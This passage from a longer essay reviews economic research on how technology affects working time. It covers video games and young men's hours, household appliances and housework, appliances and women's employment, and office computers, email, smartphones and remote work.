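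Many American workers also had little extra pay to trade for free time. Boppart and Krusell point out that median wages have barely grown in the United States, and that inequality began to widen in the late 1970s, about when hours per adult began to rise. In their model with Olsson, though, inequality explains only part of the American trend in hours. To match the rise in women's hours, they had to assume that working felt about 5.5 times as burdensome to women in the 1960s as in 2008. The difference could reflect discrimination, social disapproval, a lack of day care or heavier housework, and the model cannot separate their effects.

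### When free time gets better

Technology can also make people want to work less, by improving what they do with their time off. A video game, for example, costs little and can fill hundreds of hours. Wanting a new kitchen is instead a reason to work, because it is expensive and takes up little free time.

*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) uses American time diaries to compare 2004–07 with 2014–17, excluding full-time students under 25. Among men aged 21 to 30, paid work fell from 38.4 hours a week to 36.6, and leisure rose by 2.3 hours. Recreational computing, which includes gaming, rose by 2.7 hours, from 3.3 to 6.1, so their other leisure shrank slightly. Computing time did not change among men aged 31 to 55. The survey's gaming category also includes cards and board games, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the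 increase.

But young men may have played more because they had lost their jobs. To account for this, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people divide extra free time among activities by comparing groups of young men who differed in education, industry and region. The Great Recession hit some of these groups much harder than others, for reasons that presumably had little to do with their taste for games. When a group's total leisure was 1 percent higher, its computing time was about 2.5 percent higher, while its time on eating, sleeping and personal care was only about 0.8 percent higher. They call computing a "leisure luxury" because it takes up a disproportionate share of any additional free time.

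Aguiar and colleagues then estimated how much young men's time on computing would have risen without better games and computers. They based this on time spent eating, sleeping and on personal care, assuming that these had not become more enjoyable. That time rose by 6.7 log points (for small changes, a log point is close to one percent). Given how people divide extra leisure, computing would then have risen by 22 log points. It rose by 60, or a little over 80 percent, and they attribute the remaining 38 to better games and computers.

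By their estimate, this improvement made an hour of young men's free time 2.5 percent more valuable, which has the same effect on the choice between work and leisure as a 2.5 percent pay cut that leaves them no poorer. Earlier studies suggest that a 1 percent change of that kind alters hours worked by about 0.86 percent, so the improvement would reduce young men's hours by about 2.2 percent, or roughly 50 minutes a week. Their hours actually fell by about 4.5 percent, so better computer leisure could account for almost half of the decline. Older men's hours fell by only 1.5 percent, and better computer leisure could account for nearly three quarters of the gap between the two groups' declines.

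The three-quarters figure assumes that employers would hire any number of young men at the going wage. If employers instead raised pay when fewer young men wanted to work, hours would have fallen by less. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about 0.4 to 4 percent. But the method does not attribute every drop in hours to games. When Aguiar and colleagues applied it to the Great Recession, during which young men's hours fell by about 10 percent, they attributed only about a tenth of the drop to better computer leisure.

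Better leisure does not always lead people to take more of it. If an activity soon becomes tiresome, people may get what they want from an improved version in less time and go back to work. Computing reduced young men's working hours because they were willing to spend so much time on it. The estimated effect was close to zero for older men and a 0.8 percent fall in hours for women aged 21 to 30. Even for young men, the effect over a decade equals only five or six years of the long-run decline in hours.

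### Does faster growth mean longer hours?

One result seems to contradict the long decline in working hours. In *Technological Growth and Hours in the Long Run*, Reif, Tesfaselassie and Wolters studied 15 rich countries between 1963 and 2006 and found that hours per working-age person were higher when technology was improving faster. When the trend growth rate was one percentage point higher, hours were 0.9 to 2.9 percent higher, depending on how they measured growth and smoothed the data.

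This explanation works even with the standard preferences, under which the level of productivity has no effect on hours. In a fast-growing economy, investment takes a larger share of output, so people consume a smaller share of what they produce. An extra dollar of consumption is then worth more to them relative to an hour off, so they work longer. In the model, one extra percentage point of growth raises hours by 0.3 to 3.4 percent, depending on how easily machines can replace labor.

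The evidence is weaker than the headline range suggests. The effect is not statistically significant when Reif and colleagues use averages for whole decades, and it shrinks to about 0.3 percent or less in a smaller sample of ten countries from 1975. In four of the 15 countries, the share of output that people consume does not move with growth and hours as the explanation requires.

Even if the result is right, hours can still fall over time, because the result concerns how fast productivity is growing, while the long decline in hours concerns how high productivity has become. Suppose two countries start out equally productive, but one grows at 2 percent a year and the other at 3 percent. On the estimates of Reif and colleagues, people in the faster-growing country work perhaps 1 to 3 percent more, as a one-time difference. But that country also gets richer faster, which with a $\nu$ of 0.2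 lowers its hours by an additional 0.2 percent each year, so after 5 to 15 years its people work less than those in the slower-growing country.

The long decline in hours may have produced part of the correlation. France, Italy and Japan grew quickly in the 1960s while they were catching up with the United States, and growth slowed as they became rich. If people work less as they get richer, hours would have fallen just as growth slowed, even if the growth rate itself had no effect. Reif and colleagues control for taxes and for changes common to all the countries, but not for how productive each country had become, so their estimates may partly reflect this income effect.

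## Why did household appliances save so little time?

Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, estimates that American housewives did about 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and still did more than 52 in 1960. These figures include cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping and looking after children, but not playing with them. Over the same period, most American homes acquired electricity, running water, a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner. The small decline is surprising because labor-saving technology might be expected to produce free time more readily at home than in a factory. A housewife has no employer to fill the hours that a machine frees, and nobody pays her more for working longer.

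### The washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the car

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the best-known explanation in a 1983 book and in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in *Invention & Technology*. She argues that machines removed much of the drudgery from housework but few of the hours, because housewives began doing jobs they had once paid others to do, kept their homes cleaner, and took on tasks their grandmothers never had.

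Before the electric washer, many households paid a laundress, including some very poor ones in which the wife was disabled or worked full-time. By the 1920s nearly every urban neighborhood also had a commercial steam laundry. A family that bought a machine could stop paying for either because the housewife's labor was unpaid, so she spent more time on laundry. Families who had always washed by hand used the machine to wash more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives began putting two fresh sheets on the bed each week instead of one, and teenagers started changing their underwear every day instead of every weekend.

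By the 1980s, Cowan writes, the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. But the time spent on laundry hardly changed, averaging 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

If these figures are about right, people could wash roughly ten times as many clothes per hour of work, and the rebound offset the whole saving. That would imply a demand elasticity of about 1, measured with respect to hours of work instead of price. But laundresses and commercial laundries had previously done some of the additional laundry, so housewives' hours alone must understate the fall in the total time Americans spent washing clothes.

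The vacuum cleaner arrived as servants were becoming scarcer. Cowan cites census figures showing one household servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920, and restrictions on immigration then reduced the supply further. In well-off homes, wives took over the cleaning from maids, using a vacuum cleaner instead of a broom. General Electric advertised its model in 1918 as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for a raise. Early models were also heavy. One home economist measured a student's metabolism and found that the student used more energy vacuuming a carpet than sweeping it with a hard broom, although the vacuum cleaner did a better job.

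Most families had never had a maid. For them, a vacuum cleaner often came with a bigger home and wall-to-wall carpet. They used to beat their rugs outdoors twice a year, but now they vacuumed every week or even every day.

The car added more driving and shopping to housework. In the early twentieth century, the grocer, the milkman and the doctor came to the house. Once most families owned a car, shops could drop their delivery services, and doctors found they earned more if patients came to them. According to a time-use researcher whom Cowan quotes, women spent less than two hours a week on the road and in stores in the 1920s, and about a full working day a week by 1974. Delivery men used to do much of this work for pay, so when women took it over, it dropped out of the statistics on paid hours.

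The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that household standards rose in the first half of the twentieth century because germ theory and the new science of nutrition persuaded many housewives that a clean house and good food would protect their families from disease. On this view, they spent the time that machines saved on their children's health, which seems sensible. Rising incomes and bigger houses would also have led families to want more cleaning, and it is hard to separate this effect from that of the new ideas about health.

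The amount of housework families did depended on more than equipment. Ramey argues that poor families with neither servants nor appliances managed by doing less. They had less space to clean, ate bakery bread and canned food, and put up with more dirt.

### How far did housework fall before 1965?

The evidence that housework time barely changed comes largely from studies funded under the Purnell Act of 1925, which paid for research on rural life. Home economists used the money to have thousands of housewives keep time diaries for seven days. The sociologist Joann Vanek analyzed twelve of these studies in the 1970s, compared them with a national survey from 1965, and concluded that housewives in the 1960s did slightly more housework than those of the 1920s. Ramey went back to the original studies and found an average of 51.9 hours a week. The average differed little between farms and towns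 or between the 1920s and the 1950s, and women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

Many economists believed that housework had fallen steeply because they relied on figures from the economist Stanley Lebergott, which imply that housewives' weekly hours fell by about 42 between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced these figures to two sources. One was a dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914, in which housewives estimated that they did 56 hours of housework a week. Relatives and hired help added another 46, for a total of 102 hours per household. Lebergott mistook the table for the whole household for one about the housewife alone. His other source, the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, had assumed a twelve-hour day for a hypothetical example.

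But Vanek's critics were right that the women who kept diaries in the 1920s were not typical of the country. To correct for this, Ramey used one large study from that decade to estimate how housework varied with a woman's circumstances. A housewife with no children and at least some high school did 44 hours a week. A baby under one added 17 hours, a youngest child between one and five added almost seven, and each child of six or over added nearly two. Women who had not gone beyond eighth grade did about six hours more than the rest, but electricity and plumbing made no detectable difference.

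She then applied these numbers to census data on families and schooling to get estimates of 58 hours in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. The decline of about six hours comes entirely from smaller families and better-educated wives, because her formula includes no other factors. The decline by itself is therefore no evidence about appliances.

Her check on the formula is better evidence. The relationship from the 1920s closely predicts the hours housewives reported in the national survey of 1965, and a formula estimated from the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for the women of the 1920s, who actually did 52.7. Neither prediction would have been so close if appliances had greatly reduced housework on balance. But the net effect would also be near zero if machines saved many hours and higher standards added as many back. The estimate for 1900 is less certain than the later ones because it projects the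 1920s relationship backward.

The total also hides a change in what housewives did. Compared with the 1920s, those of 1965 spent less time on food and clothing and more on shopping, travel, managing the household and looking after people. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, recovered many of the original farm diaries from the National Archives and compared them with later ones. They found that rural women's time on cooking and cleaning kept falling over 85 years, while child care and shopping took back part of the saving. (Some economists link the later rise in child care to rivalry for college places.)

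Gershuny and Harms present this as a refutation of Vanek, but the two results are partly compatible. Vanek compared all housework up to 1965, while Gershuny and Harms find the clearest decline in cooking and cleaning, over a period that extends decades past 1965. The cause is still disputed. Appliances can explain little in Ramey's figures for the years before 1965, but Gershuny and Harms attribute most of the shifts in their longer period to changes in behavior, including the use of labor-saving technology, rather than to family size or paid jobs.

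The decline in domestic service may explain much of why appliances saved housewives so little time. Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week per household in 1900 and only one in 1950, averaged over all American households. Appliances could therefore have saved about seven hours of work a week in the average home without giving the housewife any free time, because servants had worked those hours in 1900. In the 1920s, two women told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd that their machines roughly made up for not having a maid.

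### Why housework fell after 1965

Women's housework did eventually fall. Ramey estimates that American women aged 18 to 64, with or without a job, averaged 47 hours of housework a week in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. Half of the century's decline came between 1965 and 1975. Men of the same age did 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, and about half of that increase came before 1965. The combined average for both sexes therefore changed little over the century.

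More women were taking jobs, and women with jobs do less housework, but this cannot explain the whole drop. Full-time housewives also cut their housework by eight hours a week between 1965 and 1975. After Ramey allowed for changes in families and schooling, the drop was still seven hours. Laundry and clothing care accounted for three of those hours, cooking and washing up for two, and shopping and household management for most of the rest. Time on child care did not change. Housewives' hours stayed roughly level after 1975 and were around 45 a week by 2005.

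This contradicts part of what Cowan wrote. She said that housewives were still doing fifty to sixty hours of housework a week in 1980, but Ramey's figures are well below that by then. Cowan's thesis fits the years from 1900 to about 1965, but it fails as a general rule that housework expands to fill whatever time machines save.

The pattern could end, because the causes she identified have limits. Losing a maid or grocery deliveries can each add to a family's housework only once. Standards of cleanliness can keep rising for longer, but there is a limit to how often people want clean sheets. Once families have as much cleanliness as they want, better technology should start to save time, much as Bessen found for jobs in industry.

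It is less clear which improvements mattered. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more than vacuum cleaners and washing machines had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement, without settling the question. Cowan thought no-iron fabrics had made the family wash bigger, because shirts that used to go to the dry cleaner went into the washing machine instead. Both could be right if polyester meant more washing but much less ironing.

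The shift to smaller households may have offset some of the time that technology saved. Total housework per household fell by 38 percent between 1900 and 2005, but the number of people per household fell by 44 percent. Cooking for two takes more than half as long as cooking for four, so people in smaller households must do more housework per person for the same meals and cleanliness. The overall averages are not enough to calculate the size of this effect.

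### Could cheaper appliances send women out to work?

The share of married American women in the labor force rose from about 25 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1980. An obvious explanation is that machines freed them to take jobs. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) models this idea formally, with each household deciding whether to buy the new appliances and whether the wife should take a job. In the model, as appliances get cheaper, more households buy them, housework shrinks and more wives go out to work. The paper concludes that such a model can help explain the rise in married women's employment.

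Ramey reports that other economists traced the result to two of the model's assumptions. The first is that appliances and housework combine in fixed proportions, so a given set of machines needs a certain number of hours of work, and any further hours add nothing. This assumption excludes Cowan's housewife, who uses the time saved to clean more often. The second is that a woman can do paid work for a standard week or not at all, so a modest saving of time at home can lead her to take a full-time job.

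To see what happens without these assumptions, Ramey uses a model in which a household gets satisfaction from bought goods $C_m$, home-made goods $C_h$, such as meals and clean clothes, and free time $l$. It maximizes

$$\alpha \ln C_m + \beta \ln C_h + (1-\alpha-\beta)\ln l.$$

It makes the home goods with appliances $K$ and hours of housework $N_h$, and it pays for both appliances and bought goods from $N_m$ hours of paid work at a wage $w$. If $q$ is the cost of using an appliance, the household chooses

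$$\frac{K}{N_h} = \left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{w}{q}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta$ reflects how important appliances are in home production. The elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, measures how easily appliances can replace labor. When appliances become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the household uses about $\varepsilon$ percent more of them for each hour of housework. The split between paid work and housework is then

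$$\frac{N_m}{N_h} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} + \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{w}{q}\right)^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

The effect of cheaper appliances depends on the sign of the exponent $\varepsilon - 1$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, people move from housework to paid work. If it is exactly 1, nothing changes. If it is below 1, the rebound is larger than the original saving, and people do more housework relative to paid work.

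Take a woman who is awake for 112 hours a week and spends 30 on paid work and 30 on housework. Suppose appliances make up a tenth of the cost of what she produces at home, counting her own time at her wage, and that they then become eight times cheaper relative to that wage. Her new week depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity $\varepsilon$ | Housework | Paid work | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
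| 0.5 | 32.1 | 27.9 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 52 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 25.4 | 34.6 | 52 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 42.4 | 52 |

Her free time stays at 52 hours in every row because these preferences make the income and substitution effects cancel, as they did for the worker whose wage doubled. So even when appliances greatly reduce housework, she spends all the time saved on her job.

Ramey estimates an elasticity of about 0.8 from data for the whole twentieth century. She also finds almost no relationship between the relative price of appliances and the ratio of paid work to housework. That ratio fell between 1900 and 1960, when appliances were spreading fastest. She concludes that the data do not fit the "engines of liberation" explanation.

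That conclusion is a little strong for the evidence. Wages, appliance prices and the stock of appliances all followed long trends, and two trending series can appear related by accident. Ramey calls the estimate of 0.8 merely suggestive. Her ratio also covers men and women together, so it could stay flat if appliances helped wives into jobs while husbands cut their paid hours and did more at home.

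Cowan thinks most married women took jobs because they needed the money, but that technology helped make this possible. A woman who no longer had to scrub sheets by hand or carry water could do a full day's paid work and then several hours of housework without ruining her health. Vaccines and antibiotics also helped, because mothers normally nursed the sick at home, and pneumonia could once mean six months of bed rest.

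### Testing the link with jobs

Studies of electrification offer a better test, because power lines reached some places long before others. Vidart's *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* (2024) attributes about a quarter of the rise in US women's labor force participation between 1880 and 1940 to electricity. But in her account, electricity worked mainly by creating opportunities for skilled women, not by freeing them from housework. Her model also reproduces the slow decline in housework over those years, which would be hard to explain if electricity had saved large amounts of time.

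The benefits of appliances may also have reached the next generation first. In Lewis's model (*The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change*, 2013), better household technology has an unclear immediate effect on women's employment, but it leads parents to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters are then more likely to work.

South Africa's experience looks different. In a 2011 study of rural electrification there, Taryn Dinkelman found that women's wages fell while men's earnings rose. *Decreasing Domestic Drudgery* (Loureiro and Ajayi, 2025), a review of 25 studies including hers, reports that women also spent more time on paid or other economic work. If employers had simply wanted to hire more women, women's wages would probably have risen. More hours at lower wages suggest that more women were looking for work, as they would if electricity had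 freed some of their time. The women who took jobs after electrification may also have been less skilled than those already working, which would lower the average wage without anyone's pay being cut.

Electricity can raise women's employment by creating jobs or by saving time on housework, and a rise in employment alone doesn't show which happened. To measure the effect of appliances, researchers need differences in ownership that are unrelated to whether women want jobs. Otherwise, a link between appliances and employment may only mean that women with jobs use their wages to buy washing machines.

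Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, in *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, attribute about a third of the increase in American married women's labor force participation during the 1960s to appliances. Because some women may have bought appliances as a result of having jobs, they predicted a married woman's appliance ownership from the share of single women in her state who owned them.

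Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, ran a similar analysis on Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010 and found an effect of similar size. Munro then replaced washing machines with televisions and got the same result, even though televisions don't reduce housework. Televisions may change what women want from life, but more likely the method picks up something else about places where more people own appliances, such as prosperity or better access to jobs.

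Munro also ran a test using differences in how many women worked as household servants, and found that washing machines were associated with lower women's labor force participation. Munro considers this stronger evidence of cause and effect. I would be cautious about the negative association because domestic service is itself part of women's employment, but the television result is enough to cast doubt on the original estimate.

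Cheaper appliances did seem to free women's time in rural China. *Durable Ownership, Time Allocation, and Female Labor Force Participation* (Tewari and Wang, 2021) studied a government rebate on goods such as refrigerators and washing machines. Eligible households bought more appliances and did significantly less housework, and women in them did considerably more paid work. The response was strongest among women with only primary education. Children may also benefit. *Household investment in durable appliances and outcomes for children* (Kerr, 2019) found that Chinese children aged 12 to 18 did less housework and were more likely to attend school when their families owned such appliances.

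In Peru, the price of imported refrigerators and washing machines fell by about three quarters relative to average income between 1994 and 2017. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, simulated a fall of that size and found that it raised women's labor force participation by 4 percentage points. They describe this as about a tenth of the actual increase, but the actual increase was 22 points, so the share would be nearer a fifth. On either figure, most of the increase had other causes.

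### Why a stove may save more time than a washing machine

Loureiro and Ajayi looked for studies from low- and middle-income countries that could separate cause from correlation. Of the 25 they found, 14 concerned cooking fuel or stoves, seven electricity and four water. The largest time savings were around nine hours a week for cooking technology, around nine for electricity and almost four for water. None of the 25 studies examined washing machines, dishwashers or vacuum cleaners. Tewari and Wang's work on the Chinese rebate seems to fill part of this gap, but it covers several appliances together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the washing machine.

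The large savings may not reflect total housework. Where a study did not report that total, Loureiro and Ajayi used the most time-consuming single task, usually cooking. In one of the studies, bottled gas reduced cooking time but did not significantly change total domestic work. In another, from rural India, electrification added more than four hours a week to the time women spent on cooking, cleaning and similar tasks. That study did not measure time spent fetching fuel and water, so their total work may still have fallen.

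Savings also depend on whether people use the new technology. In *Time for Clean Energy?*, Afridi, Debnath and colleagues (2022) analyzed an experiment in 150 Indian villages, some of which received information about the health risks of cooking with wood and dung and about subsidies for bottled gas. Comparisons of similar households suggested that switching to cleaner fuel could save 19 to 20 minutes a day. A year after the campaign, women in the villages that received the full information had saved only five minutes a day. Many families kept using wood alongside gas. The researchers suggest that families had little reason to pay for fuel to save women's time because few jobs were open to women.

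*Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) compared almost 13,000 married women. Those with a stove did about 38 fewer minutes of housework a day than otherwise similar women without one. The difference for an automatic washing machine was three minutes, too small to distinguish from zero, though it was about 26 minutes among women who worked outside the home. These are correlations, and since about 95 percent of Egyptian households have a stove, those without one may be unusual in other ways.

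One possible reason for the contrast is that some technologies still require much more human time for each extra use than others. With a tap, another bucket of water takes almost no time, so a family can use far more water without anyone working longer. Gas likewise removes the trip to collect firewood. But someone still has to sort, hang, iron and fold every load from a washing machine, so a family that washes enough extra clothes can use up all the time the machine saves.

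## Did office computers shorten the working day?

Office computers probably didn't shorten the working day by much. Word processors, spreadsheets and email greatly reduced the time it takes to produce a document, a forecast or a message, but offices then produced far more of them. Each one still takes up time, because someone has to check it and other people have to read it. The clearest time saving came decades later, when computers let many people work from home and skip the commute.

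### Word processors and spreadsheets

On a typewriter, adding a paragraph to page two could mean retyping every page after it. A word processor removed the retyping, so people revised more. *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (Attewell, 1994) describes a controlled study in which writers made nearly five times as many changes on a word processor as by hand. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of the changes to the wording made the text easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better overall.

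Another study covered more than a thousand American tax auditors who used laptops. The auditors believed the computers improved the quality of their work, but their case files showed no gain in quality or speed, and using some programs was associated with slower work. Many of their colleagues thought taxpayers would accept an unfavorable audit more readily if the report was word-processed, but this turned out to be false.

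The word processor also changed who did the typing. Companies at first put these machines in central typing departments. As they switched to personal computers, editing moved to department secretaries and then increasingly to managers and professionals. An executive may finish a memo sooner by typing it than by handing it to a secretary, but an hour of the executive's time costs the firm much more than an hour of the secretary's. Like the housewife who bought a washing machine and stopped paying a laundress, the executive has taken on work that someone else used to be paid to do.

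Spreadsheets made calculations easier to revise, as word processors did for text. Someone who worked out a budget on paper had to redo much of it to see what would happen if sales were 5 percent lower. In a spreadsheet, changing one number updates every figure that depends on it, so managers could ask for many scenarios instead of one. In several firms that Attewell studied, almost any request for new machinery had to include a spreadsheet model of its costs and returns, often with charts. Earlier managers might have sent a short memo. Managers spent many hours on these proposals, often at home.

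It is doubtful that all the extra scenarios led to better decisions. In a series of experiments, managers and business students who could try out scenarios on a spreadsheet planned production no better than those who couldn't, but believed they had done better. Scenarios helped in some other studies, but not in all of them.

The best figures on how much work expanded come from Attewell's survey of 187 firms in the New York area. He asked managers about specific computer systems, such as those for processing invoices or analyzing loan risks. Across 489 systems, output per worker was on average 78 percent higher than with the previous technology, and the volume of work was 76 percent higher. These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.98 in the rebound formula, so the labor needed fell by only about 1 percent. Some systems added jobs and others cut them, but total employment in the firms rose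 slightly. By contrast, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had predicted that office automation would eliminate 11 million American jobs by 1990.

These are managers' estimates, and some of the 76 percent increase in workload might have happened anyway, because a firm with a growing number of invoices is more likely to buy a system for processing them. A study of 40 industries between 1972 and 1978 found that clerical employment fell by 1.8 percent for every 10 percent increase in computers. But that study held output constant, which excludes the rebound, so the two results are compatible.

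Bunk's essay *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder* claims that computers increased office labor. Attewell's survey supports a weaker claim, that the work grew about as fast as the capacity to do it.

Much of the extra output was internal paperwork that customers didn't pay for. This may be one reason early studies struggled to find any effect of computers on the productivity of whole firms or industries. Without such an effect, workers would have had no gain to take as free time. But Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Beyond Computation*, concluded from data on individual firms that computers did raise productivity, and that this link appeared well before national productivity figures improved. The benefits depended heavily on whether firms also changed how they organized work.

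### How email moves work to the reader

If an email takes five minutes to write and one minute to read, sending it to one colleague uses six minutes of the firm's time. Sending it to twenty uses 25 minutes, but the sender still spends only five. Before email, each additional copy of a memo took some effort and paper, which gave the sender a reason to leave people out.

Microsoft (2025) analyzed activity in its own office software outside the European Union and found that the average worker received 117 emails a day. Emails to 20 or more people had risen 7 percent in a year, while one-to-one threads had fallen 5 percent. People spent less than a minute on most emails. At half a minute each, 117 emails would take about an hour.

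Organizations can shift work onto each other in the same way. When American hospitals and doctors began billing by computer, patients sent their insurers far more duplicate bills, and clerks handling claims by hand had to avoid paying twice. According to Attewell, this was one reason insurers computerized their claims departments in the 1970s.

Email also interrupts people. *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons* cites a study in which workers attended to 70 percent of emails within six seconds of their arrival and then took an average of 64 seconds to return to what they had been doing. At that rate, someone who received 117 emails a day would lose almost an hour and a half getting back to work, though people who get that many presumably stop attending to each one as it arrives.

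Whether email makes people work longer is less clear. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (Czerwinski, Johns and Iqbal, 2016) followed 40 office workers for two working weeks with computer logs, body sensors and daily surveys. Those who spent more time on email felt less productive and were more stressed. But a crisis at work produces both stress and email, so the correlation doesn't show that email caused the stress.

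In *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*, Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011) tested the link with working time more directly. They also found that people who spent more time on email felt more overloaded. Earlier studies had assumed this was because email made people work longer, but they found no evidence for that. They argue that email had become a symbol of overload, which kept people from noticing other sources of it, possibly including too many meetings or deadlines. If they are right, complaints about email are poor evidence that it increased hours. The people they studied also felt better able to cope the more email they got through, so cutting back on it could have felt worse in the short run.

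### Smartphones and the autonomy paradox

The BlackBerry, a handheld email device, had 2 million users by November 2004, according to *CrackBerries* (Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates). It gave professionals more choice over when and where they worked. A consultant could leave the office at five, have dinner with her children and answer a client at nine.

When a professional answers a client's question at nine in the evening, the client learns that she is available then. He sends his next question in the evening too, and her colleagues start to do the same. Someone who waits until morning now seems slow, even though a few years earlier nobody would have expected an answer before then. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, found this pattern among professionals who used mobile email. Each saw working anywhere and at any time as a sign of personal freedom, but together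 they raised expectations of availability until they found it hard to disconnect.

No individual can easily reverse this, because the first person to switch off her phone looks less committed than the rest. It also need not increase anyone's total hours. The consultant may do as much work as before but have less control over when she does it. Lab Manager's *After-Hours Email Expectations Hurt Employee Well-Being* describes a survey of 385 workers that therefore measured employers' expectations separately from time spent on email after work. Liuba Belkin, who co-wrote the study, warns that an "always on" culture may prevent people from fully disengaging from work and eventually lead to chronic stress.

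Perlow and Porter (2009), in *Making Time Off Predictable*, tried to change the expectation for whole teams at once. In their survey of 1,000 consultants, bankers, lawyers and other professionals, 94 percent reported working at least 50 hours a week. Most also said they spent 20 to 25 hours a week monitoring their BlackBerrys outside the office. These are recalled estimates, which tend to be too high, and monitoring a phone is not the same as working.

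The experiments took place at the Boston Consulting Group. In the first, each of four consultants had to take one full day off a week, and the firm added a fifth consultant so that the client still got the equivalent of four full-time people. In the second, the team got no extra staff, and each member stopped work, including checking messages, at 6 p.m. on one scheduled evening a week. Both teams met every week to discuss whether people had taken their time off and what was getting in the way.

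Consultants on both teams resisted at first, partly because they feared for their promotions. But members of the second team took 98 percent of their free evenings in the week planned. *The Winning Formula*, a chapter of Perlow's book *Sleeping with Your Smartphone*, reports that the team's average week fell from 65 hours to 58. One free evening would normally save less than seven hours, so they apparently did not just move the work to other days.

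After ten more teams had joined, consultants in the experiments rated their work higher than other consultants did on each of six seven-point scales, including job satisfaction and work-life balance. The differences ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 points. Four years after the second experiment began, 88 percent of consulting staff in the firm's Boston office were taking part, according to *Small Steps, Big Results*, another chapter of the book.

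This is good evidence that consultants had been more available than their clients needed, but weaker evidence about the effect of phones. Perlow and Porter chose the first two teams themselves, and the drop from 65 to 58 hours a week compares one team at different stages of one project. The weekly meetings and the partners' support may also have mattered as much as the ban on checking email.

### A longer day is not the same as more hours

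Someone who answers one email at 7 a.m. and another at 10 p.m. has a workday that spans 15 hours, but may have worked for only six of them. Large data sets from email and calendar software mostly measure this span, because they record when people send messages and hold meetings but not what they do in between.

A study of the 2020 lockdowns found that the span of the workday remained longer after lockdown in some cities, including New York, but returned to its earlier length in others, the Daily Herald reported. Jeffrey Polzer, one of the researchers, cautioned that a longer span doesn't necessarily mean people worked more hours. Total time in meetings fell by 11.5 percent, or nearly 20 minutes a day.

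Microsoft was less careful when it described an "infinite workday" in 2025. It reported that meetings after 8 p.m. had risen by 16 percent in a year, but did not say how common they had been. Its most striking figure, an interruption every two minutes, covers only the fifth of users who receive the most messages and meeting invitations, at 275 a day. That is hard to reconcile with its figures for the average worker, whose 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day already add up to 270. Microsoft also sells the AI tools it recommends as part of the solution.

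Time diaries show the reverse trend. Pabilonia and Vernon (2025), in *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?*, find that the share of American work done on weekday evenings, at night and on weekends declined between 2003 and 2024. They also compare how long people worked with how long their workday lasted. In 2023–24, the averages for weekdays with at least four hours of work were:

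| | Paid work, hours | First to last work, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Men, all work on-site | 8.77 | 9.34 |
| Men, all work at home | 8.57 | 9.69 |
| Men, both places in one day | 9.20 | 11.64 |
| Women, all work on-site | 8.3 | 8.82 |
| Women, all work at home | 8.3 | 9.40 |
| Women, both places in one day | 8.86 | 11.52 |

On most days when people worked both at the office and at home, they brought work home for the evening. For women, a day split between the two lasted 2.7 hours longer than a day entirely on-site but included only about half an hour more paid work. After the pandemic, the share of workdays split this way fell from 12 to 10 percent for men and from 11 to 9 percent for women.

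### Did computers change total hours?

Official hours data show no large drop in working time as computers spread, but they are an imprecise test of the effect of office computers. Full-time hours had largely stopped falling by 1980 in Huberman and Minns's figures, but these cover production workers, not office staff. College-educated American men, who are more likely to have office jobs, even lost leisure over the next decades. The American Time Use Survey began only in 2003, when computers were already standard in most offices, so it cannot show how working time changed when they were introduced.

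Even precise data on office workers' hours since 1980 would not isolate the effect of computers, because over the same decades more women took jobs and the extra pay for working long hours grew in many professions. Without computers, hours might have fallen, or they might have risen more.

A convincing test would compare similar workers who got computers at different times, for reasons unrelated to how busy they were. The studies of word processors and spreadsheets measured output and quality, and those of email mainly measured how people felt. Attewell's survey comes closest, but it covers the number of employees, not how long they worked. The causal evidence on computers and hours is therefore very weak. It is reasonable to conclude that computers did not make the working week much shorter, but the evidence does not justify saying that they lengthened it.

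### What working from home gave back

Remote work saved people time. Pabilonia and Vernon compared about 9,000 time diaries from American employees aged 22 to 64 in 2017–18 with nearly 5,800 from 2023–24. The share who worked entirely from home rose from 2 or 3 percent to 10 percent among men and 14 percent among women, and another 11 percent worked from home on some days. Employees saved an average of 52 minutes of commuting on a day they worked from home.

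People kept much of this time for themselves. In 2023–24, men working at home slept 23 minutes longer than men on-site and had more leisure. Women working at home spent 24 minutes more on housework and care, so some of their saved time went into unpaid work. Over the whole week, mothers who worked remotely did more child care and no less paid work than those who worked on-site.

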